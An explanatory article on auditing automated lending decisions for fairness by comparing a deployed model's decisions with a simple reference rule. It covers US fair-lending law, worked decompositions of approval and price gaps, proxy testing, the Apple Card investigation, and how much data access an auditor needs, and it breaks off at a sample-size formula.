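# Auditing automated lending decisions against a reference rule: what an auditor can and cannot establish about fairness

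## What is an audit against a reference rule?

An audit against a reference rule tests a deployed model, which here means an automated lending system whose decisions real applicants receive. The auditor takes applications that the model has already decided, runs them through a simple rule that anyone can read, called the reference rule, and studies the cases in which the two disagree. Usually the auditor wants to know whether the deployed model is unfair to a protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as race or sex, that the law forbids lenders to discriminate on.

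In the United States that prohibition rests mainly on the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages and other housing transactions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers all credit. Lenders have used algorithms for most of the time since, and Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, think that lenders' compliance programmes are probably the longest-running algorithmic fairness work. There is still no agreed method. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, and one engineer told them that in testing for disparities "there is no black and white, right or wrong, answer here".

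### From application to price

Suppose a woman applies online for a $10,000 loan, to be repaid over three years. The software collects her credit report, the income and job details she entered on the form, and, on some platforms, less traditional facts such as her education. A statistical model uses this data to produce a risk score, an estimate of the chance that she will fail to repay. If the score is above a cut-off, the software denies the application. Otherwise, it sets an interest rate and offers her the loan. If she accepts, she either repays the loan over the next three years or defaults.

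Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a US platform that works in this way, with no human hand in either approval or pricing. The platform aims for a target return on each loan, and the target rises with the loss it expects. It measures that loss by the cumulative loss rate, the share of the principal that it expects never to collect:

L = (1/P₀) × Σₜ f(t) × (Pₜ − Rₜ)

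P₀ is the sum lent, f(t) is the probability that the borrower defaults in period t, Pₜ is the principal she still owes at that point, and Rₜ is what the lender expects to recover afterwards. Suppose our applicant has a 4% chance of defaulting after one year, when she would owe $7,000 and the lender would recover $500. She also has a 3% chance of defaulting after two years, when she would owe $4,000 and the lender would recover nothing. The expected loss is 0.04 × $6,500 + 0.03 × $4,000 = $380, or 3.8% of the loan. A riskier applicant has a higher L and so pays a higher rate.

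An auditor can examine several points along this line, though seldom all of them. Applicants hold some of the evidence. Upstart (2020), an online lending platform, listed the documents its applicants receive in a filing to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer credit. These include a notice of adverse action, which gives a denied applicant the lender's reasons, and a disclosure about risk-based pricing. Mortgages also have a public loan-by-loan record. FFIEC (2026), the joint council of the federal bank regulators, released the 2025 records of 4,782 institutions. The files for individual lenders are modified to protect borrowers' privacy, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *2025 HMDA Modified Loan Application Register Data Published* (2026) explains.

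Coots and colleagues had much more access. They had every variable the platform's model used for 79,251 loans made in 2019, along with the interest rate, target return and monthly repayments. They could also see which of another 125,345 applications, from 2021 to 2023, were turned down. The lender withheld its risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same inputs. They also had no record of anyone's race or sex, because US law bars lenders from collecting this information about most applicants outside the mortgage market. The platform estimated race from surname and place of residence, and sex from first name.

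### The rule and its sources

A reference rule can be very short. For example, a rule might approve an application if the credit score is at least 660 and the debt-to-income ratio is at most 43%. A credit score is a number that a scoring company computes from a person's record of borrowing and repayment. Most US scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower predicted chance of default. The debt-to-income ratio is the applicant's total monthly debt payments divided by her monthly income before tax. Someone who earns $5,000 a month and has $2,300 in monthly debt payments has a ratio of 46%, so she fails the rule whatever her credit score.

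People can disagree about how to apply even a rule this short. If the same person also earns about $610 a month in overtime, and the auditor counts it as income, her ratio drops to 41% and she passes. An auditor who publishes the rule therefore also has to publish the definition of income.

Once the definitions are settled, the reference rule either approves or denies each application, and the auditor can compare the rule's decision with the deployed model's. If the rule approves an application and the model denies it, that is a denial against the rule. The reverse is an approval against the rule. The weight such a case deserves depends on the rule's source, and auditors draw on four sources.

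The most readily available reference rule is the lender's own written policy, and bank supervisors start there. Under the FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a manual that five federal agencies issued jointly in 2009, examiners read the files of borderline applicants to see whether the underwriter followed the lender's policy in denying them, and whether the facts on file support the stated reason. Because the lender chose the policy, it can hardly dismiss a departure from that policy as irrelevant. But an audit against the policy can establish only whether the lender is consistent, since a lender could write an unfair policy and follow it faithfully.

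Public mortgage programmes supply standards that the lender did not write. US government-backed programmes commonly apply theirs through an automated underwriting system (AUS), software that gives a recommendation on whether a loan meets the programme's requirements. The programme can decide which loans it will back, but it cannot tell a lender which loans to make. Many lenders add stricter requirements of their own, called overlays.

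Where neither document exists, or neither is any good, the auditor can fit a model to data, as Coots and colleagues did with their substitute. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it rated the defaulter as riskier about two times in three. A fitted model is only as credible as its predictions are accurate, and anyone with the data can check them. It is also much more complex than a two-line rule, and an auditor who wants outsiders to follow the comparison has to publish the model. The Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments* describes an official use of a similar reference. In return for the CFPB's assurance that it would not take action against the product, Upstart gave the Bureau its model's outcomes alongside those of a hypothetical model that used only traditional credit variables and no machine learning. The hypothetical model represented ordinary lending practice,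 which is useful for comparison but not obviously fair.

The remaining source is expert judgement. The interagency manual relies on it heavily. Examiners pick out by eye the "marginal" applicants, those neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, and the agencies describe their procedures as a guide to examiners' judgement and not a replacement for it. An experienced examiner will notice things in a file that no formula records, but a second examiner may notice different things, and neither could repeat the review on ten thousand applications. For an automated comparison, the expert has to write the judgement down as a rule, and the justification for that rule then depends on the reasons the expert can give.

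No US regulator has settled which source to prefer. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, mentions "benchmarking to other models" as one practical way of assessing a model. This supports comparing models in general, but it does not endorse any particular benchmark, and the guidance is not enforceable. Its definition of a "model" also excludes deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a rule consisting only of two cut-offs may not count as a model.

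### Three questions

An auditor may check whether the lender followed its policy, whether it treated similar applicants alike, or whether the disparities in its decisions are justified. A lender can pass one of these checks and fail another, though people often confuse them.

The numbers for the applicant with the overtime match a case in the interagency manual. A lender counts short-term overtime for an applicant from outside the protected group, which lowers his ratio to 42%. It denies an applicant from the protected group for insufficient income at 46%, although the same allowance would have lowered her ratio to 41%. If the policy leaves overtime to the underwriter's discretion, both decisions comply with it, but the lender still has to explain why it treated two similar people differently. If the reason is the protected trait, this is disparate treatment, which requires no proof of prejudice.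 The manual's plainest example is a credit card with a limit of $750 for customers aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for those over 30.

To find such cases, examiners rank the denied applicants from the protected group by how far they fell short, separately for each reason for denial. The applicant who fell short by the least becomes the benchmark. Examiners then look through the borderline approvals in the comparison group for anyone no better qualified than the benchmark, and ask the lender to explain each such approval.

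An automated lender will pass much of this test because software that applies one formula to every file gives two applicants with identical inputs the same answer. As Coots and colleagues point out, an auditor who adjusts for every input of a model that doesn't use race will correctly find no direct effect of race. That leaves the auditor to examine the inputs themselves and the cases where employees override the score, which is where the interagency manual directs examiners to look. An input may be a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a protected trait. An applicant's college is an example, since colleges differ in their racial make-up. The National Law Review reported that in 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with a student lender whose models allegedly used the default rates of applicants' colleges and produced worse results for some racial groups.

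Whether a disparity is justified is a different matter again. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. The interagency manual imagines a lender that makes no home loans under $60,000. The minimum applies to everyone, and the lender never departs from it, yet it shuts out more minority applicants because of their incomes or the price of houses where they live. This lender has followed its policy and treated like applicants alike. What it owes is a business reason for the minimum, and even a good reason may not be enough if another policy would serve the same purpose with less harm. (The doctrine's reach is now in dispute: a CFPB rule effective from July 2026 denies that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, according to NCLC, a consumer law centre, while the Fair Housing Act and many state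 laws still impose liability for it, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes.)

An auditor must therefore choose a question before choosing a reference rule. Checking whether a lender followed its written policy requires using that policy as the reference. The policy is also a fair starting point for deciding which applicants are alike, provided the auditor keeps track of what it leaves to discretion. Using it to test whether its own requirements, such as the $60,000 minimum, are justified would be circular. A lender that never promised to apply a public programme's standard breaks no promise by departing from it, but if the programme would readily back loans that the lender refuses, the lender's claim to need its stricter requirement looks weaker. A model fitted to repayment data can help an auditor judge whether a disparity reflects real differences in risk, but not whether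 an underwriter followed the manual.

### Who audits

Government supervisors have the widest reach. They can inspect a bank without waiting for a complaint, and Black and colleagues found that lenders' staff worry more about these examinations than about lawsuits. But what supervisors look for depends on policy. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, tells its examiners in its handbook *Fair Lending* (2023) how to find disparate treatment by statistical analysis or by comparing files. In July 2025 it removed every reference to disparate impact from the handbook.

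Courts can also oversee a lender. Sheppard Mullin's *Federal Court Rejects DOJ's Request To End Oversight* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a federal judge refused to allow an early end to oversight of a Pennsylvania bank accused of redlining, or denying fair access to credit because of who lives in a neighbourhood. A court may appoint a monitor, but the monitor who examined Upstart's lending model worked under a private contract. The contract, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation and one of the parties, made the law firm Relman Colfax a neutral monitor. The firm was to test whether the model had an adverse impact on any protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory alternative would predict equally well.

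The results show why the questions should be kept separate. Relman Colfax (2024) found no quantitative evidence that the model's variables acted as close proxies for protected traits. But it did find lower approval rates for Black applicants, and an alternative model that would probably have been workable and would have narrowed the gap. The monitor had also warned earlier, as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) reported, that variables might still act as a proxy in combination, in ways the proxy tests cannot rule out. In its second report, Relman Colfax declined to say whether Upstart was complying with the law.

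Academic researchers such as Coots and colleagues audit when a lender gives them data, and consultants audit for paying clients. The consulting firm Charles River Associates tested several lenders' systems for the research group FinRegLab and concluded in *Use of Cash Flow Data in Automated Credit Underwriting* (2019) that using bank-account data did not appear to create a disparate impact in the samples it studied. But lenders probably do most of the testing themselves. Their fair lending teams can recommend a change of model, but an engineer told Black and colleagues that executives can reject the recommendation and accept the legal risk.

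### Why a raw approval gap does not settle fairness

All these auditors are likely to compute the adverse impact ratio early on, which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) note in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* that the familiar threshold of four-fifths, or 0.8, comes from federal guidelines on hiring. They regard such cut-offs as ad hoc and would replace them with formal statistical tests.

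Even a better test of whether the gap is real would not show what caused it. Suppose 1,000 people apply from a protected group and 1,000 from a comparison group. Under the rule of 660 and 43%, 500 of the protected group and 700 of the comparison group qualify. A lender that approves exactly those people follows the rule in every case, but its adverse impact ratio is 50/70, or 0.71, well under four-fifths. Now suppose that 700 protected applicants and 500 comparison applicants qualify, and the lender approves 500 qualified people from each group. The ratio is 1.0, but the lender has turned away 200 qualified applicants, all from the protected group.

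Hurlin and colleagues call equal approval rates overall "statistical parity" and equal rates among applicants in the same risk class "conditional statistical parity". A reference rule is one way to define those classes. In the swapped example, the lender satisfies statistical parity, but among applicants who pass the rule, it approves all of the comparison group and only 71% of the protected group. These two definitions of fairness are among more than twenty in the machine-learning literature, and some of the others are mathematically incompatible.

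The first lender is the harder case. Its decisions match the rule perfectly, so its entire approval gap comes from the rule. People who trust the rule will attribute the gap to differences in credit risk, while others will say the lender has automated an unfair standard. Repayment data offer some evidence, because an auditor can use them to check calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual default rates, both overall and within each group. If a model gives 100 women a 10% risk of default, about ten of them should default, and the same should hold for 100 men. The model that Coots and colleagues rebuilt had two errors that a comparison of approval rates would not have revealed: it slightly overestimated women's risk, and it underestimated Black borrowers' risk by a good deal more.

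## What do disagreements between model and rule show?

Real lending models depart from any simple rule in many cases. Part of the approval gap then comes from the rule and part from the departures, and an auditor can separate the two by counting.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, the protected group. The auditor has run every application through a reference rule and compared the result with the deployed model's decision.

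| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 360 | 150 | 510 |
| Denials against the rule | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Approvals against the rule | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Both deny | 140 | 190 | 330 |
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Lenders make a similar count when they replace an old scoring model with a new one. Experian's *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018) uses the industry's terms, "swap-ins" for people only the new model would approve and "swap-outs" for people only the old model would approve. If the rule is treated as the old model, swap-ins are approvals against the rule and swap-outs are denials against it.

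The model and the rule agree on 840 of the 1,000 applicants, or 84%. They disagree on 16.7% of group A and 15% of group B, the protected group. Most of these disagreements favour the applicant in group A but go against the applicant in group B. Among applicants whom the rule approves, the model denies 40 of 400 in group A (10%) and 50 of 200 in group B (25%). Among those whom the rule denies, the model approves 60 of 200 in group A (30%) and 10 of 200 in group B (5%). An auditor who compared only the overall disagreement rates would miss this difference and might conclude that the model follows the rule slightly more faithfully for the protected group.

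### Splitting the approval gap

The rule approves 66.7% of group A and 50% of group B, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. The model approves 420 people in A and 160 in B, which is 70% and 40%, a gap of 30 points. To get from the rule's approval rate to the model's, the auditor adds the approvals against the rule and subtracts the denials against it:

m = r + u − d

Here m is the model's approval rate for a group, r is the rule's, and u and d are the approvals and denials against the rule, each as a share of the whole group. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives the gap:

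m(A) − m(B) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [(u(A) − d(A)) − (u(B) − d(B))]

30 = 16.7 + [(10 − 6.7) − (2.5 − 12.5)] = 16.7 + 13.3

The disagreements raise group A's approval rate by 3.3 percentage points and lower group B's by 10, which adds 13.3 points to the gap the rule alone would have produced. Approving applicants the rule would deny contributes 7.5 of those points, and denying applicants it would approve contributes 5.8. An auditor who read only the files of rejected applicants, the people who complain, would miss more than half of the added gap.

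Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved the same identity in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, a study of simple models that imitate complex ones. They showed that the difference between the simple and complex models' group gaps equals the difference between the groups in average signed error, where a mistaken approval cancels a mistaken denial. A disagreement rate has no sign, so an auditor can learn little about the gap from it. With 100 disagreements in group A and 60 in group B, the model's gap could be anywhere from 48.3 points in A's favour to 15 points in B's, depending on which way the disagreements went.

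The adverse impact ratio also falls, from 0.75 under the rule to 0.57 under the model. The model approves 20% fewer people in group B than the rule does and 5% more in group A, so the ratio becomes 0.75 × 0.8 / 1.05 = 0.57.

Both ratios are below four-fifths. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), by Upstart's monitor, Relman Colfax, treats a disparity as large enough to pursue when the ratio is below 0.90. The monitor measured disparities without first adjusting for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory alternative. Under that approach, the 16.7-point disparity would need examining even if the model had added nothing to it.

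It is still useful to separate the disparity a model adds from the disparity that already existed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes an audit in which a scoring model failed the four-fifths test for every protected trait except gender, largely because the survey populations already had unequal access to finance. The study notes that a regulator would need a further method to separate the two. Comparing the model with a rule is one such method, although the baseline is then only what the chosen rule would have decided.

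### Explaining the added gap

The 13.3 points describe two sets of decisions, and several explanations would fit them. Some are dull, and an auditor should check those first.

One is that the data are wrong. The auditor may have computed the rule from an income figure that the lender later corrected, or a person may have changed the model's decision. The student lender in the Massachusetts settlement, Earnest, is an example. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which contains the terms, the state alleges that until 2018 Earnest's underwriters could override the model on both approvals and prices, and that the company had no practice for recording why. An auditor who took the final decisions for the model's would have blamed software for the choices of staff. The recorded reasons for denial were no safer a guide. When the true reason was missing from a drop-down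 menu, the state says, employees picked another one. (Earnest denied the allegations and agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025).)

The best evidence of a data error is a failed replay, in which the auditor runs the stored inputs through the stored version of the model and gets a different decision from the original. This means either the inputs have changed or somebody intervened. A replay won't catch mistakes in the credit report itself, because the stored inputs contain the same mistakes.

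Chance is the other mundane explanation. Random variation in who applied could easily produce a difference of 13.3 points among 50 people, but is unlikely to among 1,000. Chance also affects the model when the lender builds it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, gives the standard definition of "predictive multiplicity", which is that equally accurate models can make meaningfully different predictions about the same individual. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found this in medical models, where some patients' results depended on the random seed, an arbitrary number set at the start of training.

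An auditor can look for the effect of chance by retraining the lender's model many times with different seeds. If an applicant in group B who was denied a loan gets one in half of the retrained versions, her denial was close to a coin toss, and the lender will find it hard to justify. But if the added gap stays near 13 points in every version, chance explains which people in group B the model turned away but not why it turned away so many.

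Lenders will usually say that the model uses relevant information that the rule leaves out. Suppose the lender also wants applicants to have two months' payments in savings. The auditor adds this requirement to the rule, and the amended rule approves 384 people in group A (64%) and 168 in group B (42%). The rule's gap is now 22 points and the model's is still 30, so the added gap falls from 13.3 points to 8, and savings account for the 5.3-point difference. Adding a factor to the rule only moves points between the rule's gap and the added gap, so the auditor needs a reason to add it. The obvious reason is that savings predict repayment among otherwise similar applicants in both groups.

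Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, describe two opposite errors. Omitted-variable bias arises when the auditor leaves out a factor that legitimately affected the decision. Here, the auditor would blame the model for a sensible savings requirement. Included-variable bias arises when the auditor adjusts for a factor that doesn't justify the decision, and so hides a disparity. They propose adjusting only for an estimate of each person's risk, so that savings would count only to the extent that they predict default. They then test how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

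A model can also get more information than a rule from the same variables by combining them differently. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared a traditional statistical model of mortgage default with machine-learning models. They explain on VoxEU, an economics website, that they used about 10 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013, and that none of the models they compared as lending tools used race. About 65% of white and Asian borrowers looked less risky under a machine-learning model than under the traditional one, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. The estimates differed because the machine-learning model combined ordinary facts, such as income, credit score and loan size relative to the house's value, in ways the traditional model could not.

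Those combinations could have been acting as a proxy for race. Fuster and colleagues tested this by adding race to the simple model, then switching to the complex model with race still included, and measuring how much predictions improved at each step. If the complex model's advantage had come mainly from inferring who was Black or Hispanic, adding race to the simple model would have produced most of the total improvement. It produced less than 10%. Unlike tests of single variables, this test covers combinations of variables, but its result is an average over one set of mortgages with conventional inputs. The result could differ for a lender that uses applicants' colleges.

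An auditor who suspects a particular variable can test it more directly. Hurlin and colleagues offer a formal method for identifying the variables that make a scoring model fail a fairness test. A cruder method is to give every applicant the same value of the variable, rerun the model, and count how many of the 50 denials in group B become approvals. A drop in denials would show that the variable affects the model's decisions, but a good measure of risk would affect them too.

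To call an input a proxy, the auditor needs evidence that it predicts default mainly because it predicts group membership. Relman Colfax, the Upstart monitor, applied this test in its review of age. It found that some of the model's inputs were good predictors of whether a borrower was 62 or older, but did not find that they predicted default solely or largely for that reason, and concluded that they were probably not proxies. An input may also be challenged for its disparate impact. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that the college default rates Earnest's refinancing model used until September 2017 had a disparate impact, which could be true whether or not they were proxies for race.

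The rule may also be wrong. Any rule with a credit-score cut-off treats people with the same score as equally risky, but Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) found in *Credit Access in the United States* that their risk differs by race. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell delinquent on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. If the applicants in group B are Black, a model that turns down more of B's borderline applicants than the rule does might be predicting risk better. Even if it is, it might be doing so through a proxy for race.

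The rule's errors can also disadvantage the protected group. *Credit Scores* (2024) compared a widely used commercial score with a machine-learning model built from credit-report data and found that the score put 41% of consumers in the wrong risk category. The new model ranked young and low-income borrowers higher than the score did, and in most cases minority borrowers too. Fuster and colleagues found roughly the opposite, but they compared machine learning with a traditional model of their own rather than a commercial score. Whether a complex model appears to favour a group can therefore depend on which simple model it is compared with.

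Findings also conflict on how much a better model improves predictions for applicants with thin files, meaning short or sparse credit histories. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that a standard credit score was 7% to 9% less predictive for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, mainly because their files contained less useful information. Neither machine learning nor separate models for each group narrowed the gap much. *Credit Scores*, however, reports that its model improved most for borrowers with low-quality data. A model's departures from the rule among thin-file applicants may well be improvements if *Credit Scores* is right, but many of them just replace one poor guess with another if Blattner and Nelson are right. Repayment records are the natural evidence for an error in the rule, but they are missing for applicants the lender turned away.

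Finally, the model may have been built for a different purpose than the rule. Most simple rules assess only the risk of default. According to Relman Colfax, Upstart's model predicted both default and early repayment and combined them to estimate how much cash a loan would bring in. A borrower who repays a three-year loan in four months has not defaulted, but the lender earns very little interest. If people in group B repay early more often, a lender that maximises income will turn some of them down for reasons unrelated to default risk. The auditor can check for this by reading in the model's documentation what it was built to predict, and by rerunning the decisions using predicted default alone. If the added gap largely disappears, the difference in purpose explains it.

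That would not necessarily excuse it. Coots and colleagues read the US cases to mean that creditworthiness is the only accepted justification, while Relman Colfax considers it unsettled which business interests are legitimate.

### From approvals to prices

The same arithmetic works for interest rates if the reference rule sets a rate as well as a decision. Suppose that, for borrowers whom both the rule and the model approve, the rule's average rate is 10% for group A and 12% for group B, while the lender charges an average of 10.2% and 13.1%. The lender charges A 0.2 percentage points more than the rule's rate and B 1.1 points more. This difference adds 0.9 points to the rule's gap of 2 points, so the lender's gap is 2.9 points.

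The adverse impact ratio compares approval rates, so it doesn't fit prices well. Relman Colfax instead used the standardised mean difference and treated anything above 0.30 as large enough to pursue. This measure divides the gap between the group averages by the standard deviation of the rate across all borrowers. If the standard deviation is 6 points, the full gap of 2.9 points scores 0.48, and the part the model added scores only 0.15. Relman Colfax would have pursued this lender, mostly because of a disparity already present in the rule.

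An auditor should compare both approvals and interest rates, since a group can do better on one and worse on the other. In work described on VoxEU, Fuster and colleagues simulated a market of lenders using the complex model. Disadvantaged groups were more likely to get a mortgage, but the effects on interest rates were unequal. A comparison of interest rates also leaves out everyone the model denied, including the 50 people in group B whom the rule would have accepted. A lender that wrongly rejected members of a group but priced the rest fairly would therefore pass that comparison.

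### What agreement proves

Disagreement has many possible explanations, so close agreement with a fair rule might seem more conclusive. *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2022) proves a result of this kind. Its auditor privately judges the right outcome for each case and calls the model unfair whenever its output differs too much from that judgement. The proof stays the same if an explicit reference rule replaces the private judgement.

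Call the rule f and the model g, and let d measure the distance between two outcomes, such as the difference between two interest rates. The theorem needs two premises. The first is that the model is always close to the rule: for every applicant, d(g, f) is less than some number ε. The second is that the rule treats similar people similarly: for any two applicants who are alike by an agreed measure, the rule's outcomes differ by less than δ. Now take two similar applicants, 1 and 2. To get from the model's outcome for the first to its outcome for the second, go by way of the rule. The triangle inequality says that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so:

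d(g₁, g₂) ≤ d(g₁, f₁) + d(f₁, f₂) + d(f₂, g₂) < ε + δ + ε = 2ε + δ

Suppose the rule's rates for similar borrowers always differ by less than 1 percentage point, and the model's rate is always within half a point of the rule's. Then the model's rates for similar borrowers differ by less than 2 points. For instance, if the rule set rates of 10% and 10.9%, the model could set 9.5% and 11.4%. If the model's rate could differ from the rule's by up to 3 points, the limit would rise to 7 points, which would give borrowers little protection.

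If the rule treats some pair of similar people differently by more than δ, a model within ε of the rule must treat them differently by more than δ − 2ε. For example, if the rule charges two similar borrowers rates more than 4 points apart, and the model stays within half a point of the rule, the model's rates for them must differ by more than 3 points. Close agreement with an unfair rule is therefore evidence that the model is unfair. An earlier paper on the same idea, *On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems* (2020), acknowledges that a human auditor who discriminates no longer supplies a fair standard.

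Human judgement may also violate the second premise. Telukunta and Nadendla examined the predictions of 400 online workers who had read short descriptions of criminal defendants. No worker answered consistently within every group of matching descriptions, though most did so for 80% to 90% of the groups.

The theorem is of little use for approval decisions. The distance between two decisions is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, so a single disagreement makes ε so large that the bound rules nothing out. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the invented lender, which has 160 disagreements. The rule itself also treats similar applicants differently, since a cut-off at 660 denies someone with a score of 659 and approves someone with 661. The bound is useful for risk scores and prices, which can differ by small amounts.

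The theorem also requires the model to be close to the rule for every applicant, not just on average. Suppose a lender charges 950 borrowers exactly the rule's rate and the other 50 ten points more. The average departure is half a point, the same as before. But one of the 50, whom the rule would charge 11%, pays 21%, while a similar borrower pays 10%. Their rates differ by 11 points, well over the theorem's limit of 2.

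In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) study a weaker promise, that similar people will get similar treatment in all but a small share of randomly chosen pairs. This lender could make such a promise, since about 90% of all pairs of its borrowers include none of the 50. As they acknowledge, the promise doesn't protect single individuals or small groups. Every pair that breaks the similar-treatment requirement here includes at least one of the same 50 people, who could all belong to group B.

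There is some evidence that averages hide failures of this sort. Balagopalan and colleagues measured how well simple models imitated complex ones in data on income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. For some disadvantaged groups, the imitation was up to 21% worse than the average. An auditor should at least report agreement separately for each group, along with the largest departures and their direction.

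Even a model that agreed with the rule on every decision would have the rule's own gap of 16.7 points. Telukunta and Nadendla prove a looser version of this for models that only approximate the rule. If a model is within ε of the rule, and the rule's approval rates for two groups are within δ of each other, then the model's approval rates for those groups are within 2Mε + δ of each other. Here M limits how quickly approval rates can change as outcomes shift. M has to be large when many applicants are near the cut-off, because a small change in their scores then reverses many decisions. Neither result is evidence that the rule's gap is acceptable.

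The gap inherited from credit scores is large. Bakker and colleagues put the average score in 2020 at 719 for white Americans and 621 for Black Americans, so a cut-off of 660 falls between the two averages. They trace the difference mainly to missed payments in early adulthood, and find that income and wealth explain at most 10% to 35% of the gaps in missed payments. The difference in repayment is real, though its origins may be unjust. It is even larger than the scores suggest, since some of it remains among people with the same score.

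*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the economics, discusses Bohren, Hull and Imas's distinction between direct discrimination, which happens in the decision itself, and systemic discrimination, which enters through earlier stages of people's lives or through other institutions. A lender that follows a score cut-off exactly can avoid direct discrimination while its decisions still reflect extensive systemic discrimination. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) argues that the two need different remedies. If race affects the decision directly, the lender should change the model. If race works through measures such as the debt-to-income ratio, the remedies are reform of underwriting guidelines, investment in the communities affected, or redistribution of wealth. Of these, a lender can carry out only the guideline reform alone.

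## How much access and how many cases does the auditor need?

The audit of the invented lender used each applicant's group, the lender's decision, and the facts needed to apply the rule. Many outside auditors don't have all of this information, and an auditor who wants to explain a gap as well as measure it needs additional data.

| What the auditor has | Claims it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
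| Decisions and groups | Approval rates and the adverse impact ratio | Whether the groups' applications differed |
| The rule's inputs as well | Disagreements with the rule, and the gap they add | Why the model departs from the rule |
| Risk scores as well | How near each denial was to the cut-off | Whether the scores are accurate |
| All the model's inputs as well | Whether applicants with similar files got similar decisions | How the model combines the inputs |
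| The model itself | Replays, and the effect of changing one input | Whether live applicants faced the same model |
| Repayment records | Calibration among borrowers | What rejected applicants would have done |

Even the least access can support a serious finding. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm used to detect childcare benefit fraud. The institute had only tables that counted the algorithm's correct and mistaken decisions for men and women. Although it had no applicants' files and could not run the algorithm, the tables served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

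Individual records are better, provided they are complete. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other public health insurance coverage, and damaged the auditor's data in various ways. When the auditor ran the insurance model on records that lacked only two or three of its least important inputs, the estimated gap between racial groups became unreliable. Where the true gap was large, missing inputs pulled the estimate towards zero. A lender that withholds a few variables to protect privacy may therefore unintentionally look fairer than it is.

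Synthetic data (artificial records generated to resemble the real ones) understated every real disparity in the simulations. Group totals with a little random noise added to protect privacy stayed accurate in samples of more than 5,000, so a lender worried about privacy would do better to release those totals than synthetic data.

An auditor with good records but no access to the lender's model can train a copy of it, as Coots and colleagues did. Zaccour and colleagues found that a copy can support a reliable audit if the auditor knows the type and configuration of the lender's model. But training the copy uses up records, and in the reoffending case the auditor needed about 2.6 times as many.

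### Past decisions and test applications

An auditor can either study the decisions that real applicants received or submit test applications and record the answers. Past decisions include any changes employees made by hand, and they give true rates for the people who applied. But the auditor cannot choose who applied, so if few people in group B attended a particular college, the records may contain no suitable applicants to compare.

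With test applications, the auditor can submit the same file twice and change only the college. The software gives identical files identical answers, so if the two decisions differ, a single pair shows that the college affected the outcome. It does not show how often the college matters, because the share of test files that the model denies depends on which files the auditor invented. Some of those files may also not match any real person. To estimate a rate, the auditor should run a random sample of real applications through the model.

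### New York's Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, with far more access than most outsiders get. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department analysed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the complaints. It also reviewed several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained.

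The Department used regression, a statistical technique that can estimate the difference between men's and women's outcomes after adjusting for other recorded facts. The residual gap is the difference that remains after the auditor adjusts for the reference rule and other recorded risk factors. The Department concluded that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact.

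The Department also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained. The bank named factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments, and the decisions appeared to follow its credit policy. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

This is good evidence that the bank applied its policy consistently. The finding on disparate impact is harder to judge because the report gives no estimate of the residual gap and no margin of error. It also doesn't list the factors in the regression or explain how the Department determined applicants' sex, so outsiders cannot rule out included-variable bias. The Department warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality, so it did not treat the bank's criteria as beyond dispute.

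### How many cases

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the model denies rule-approved applicants at different rates in two groups. The usual design accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of rule-approved applicants needed in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

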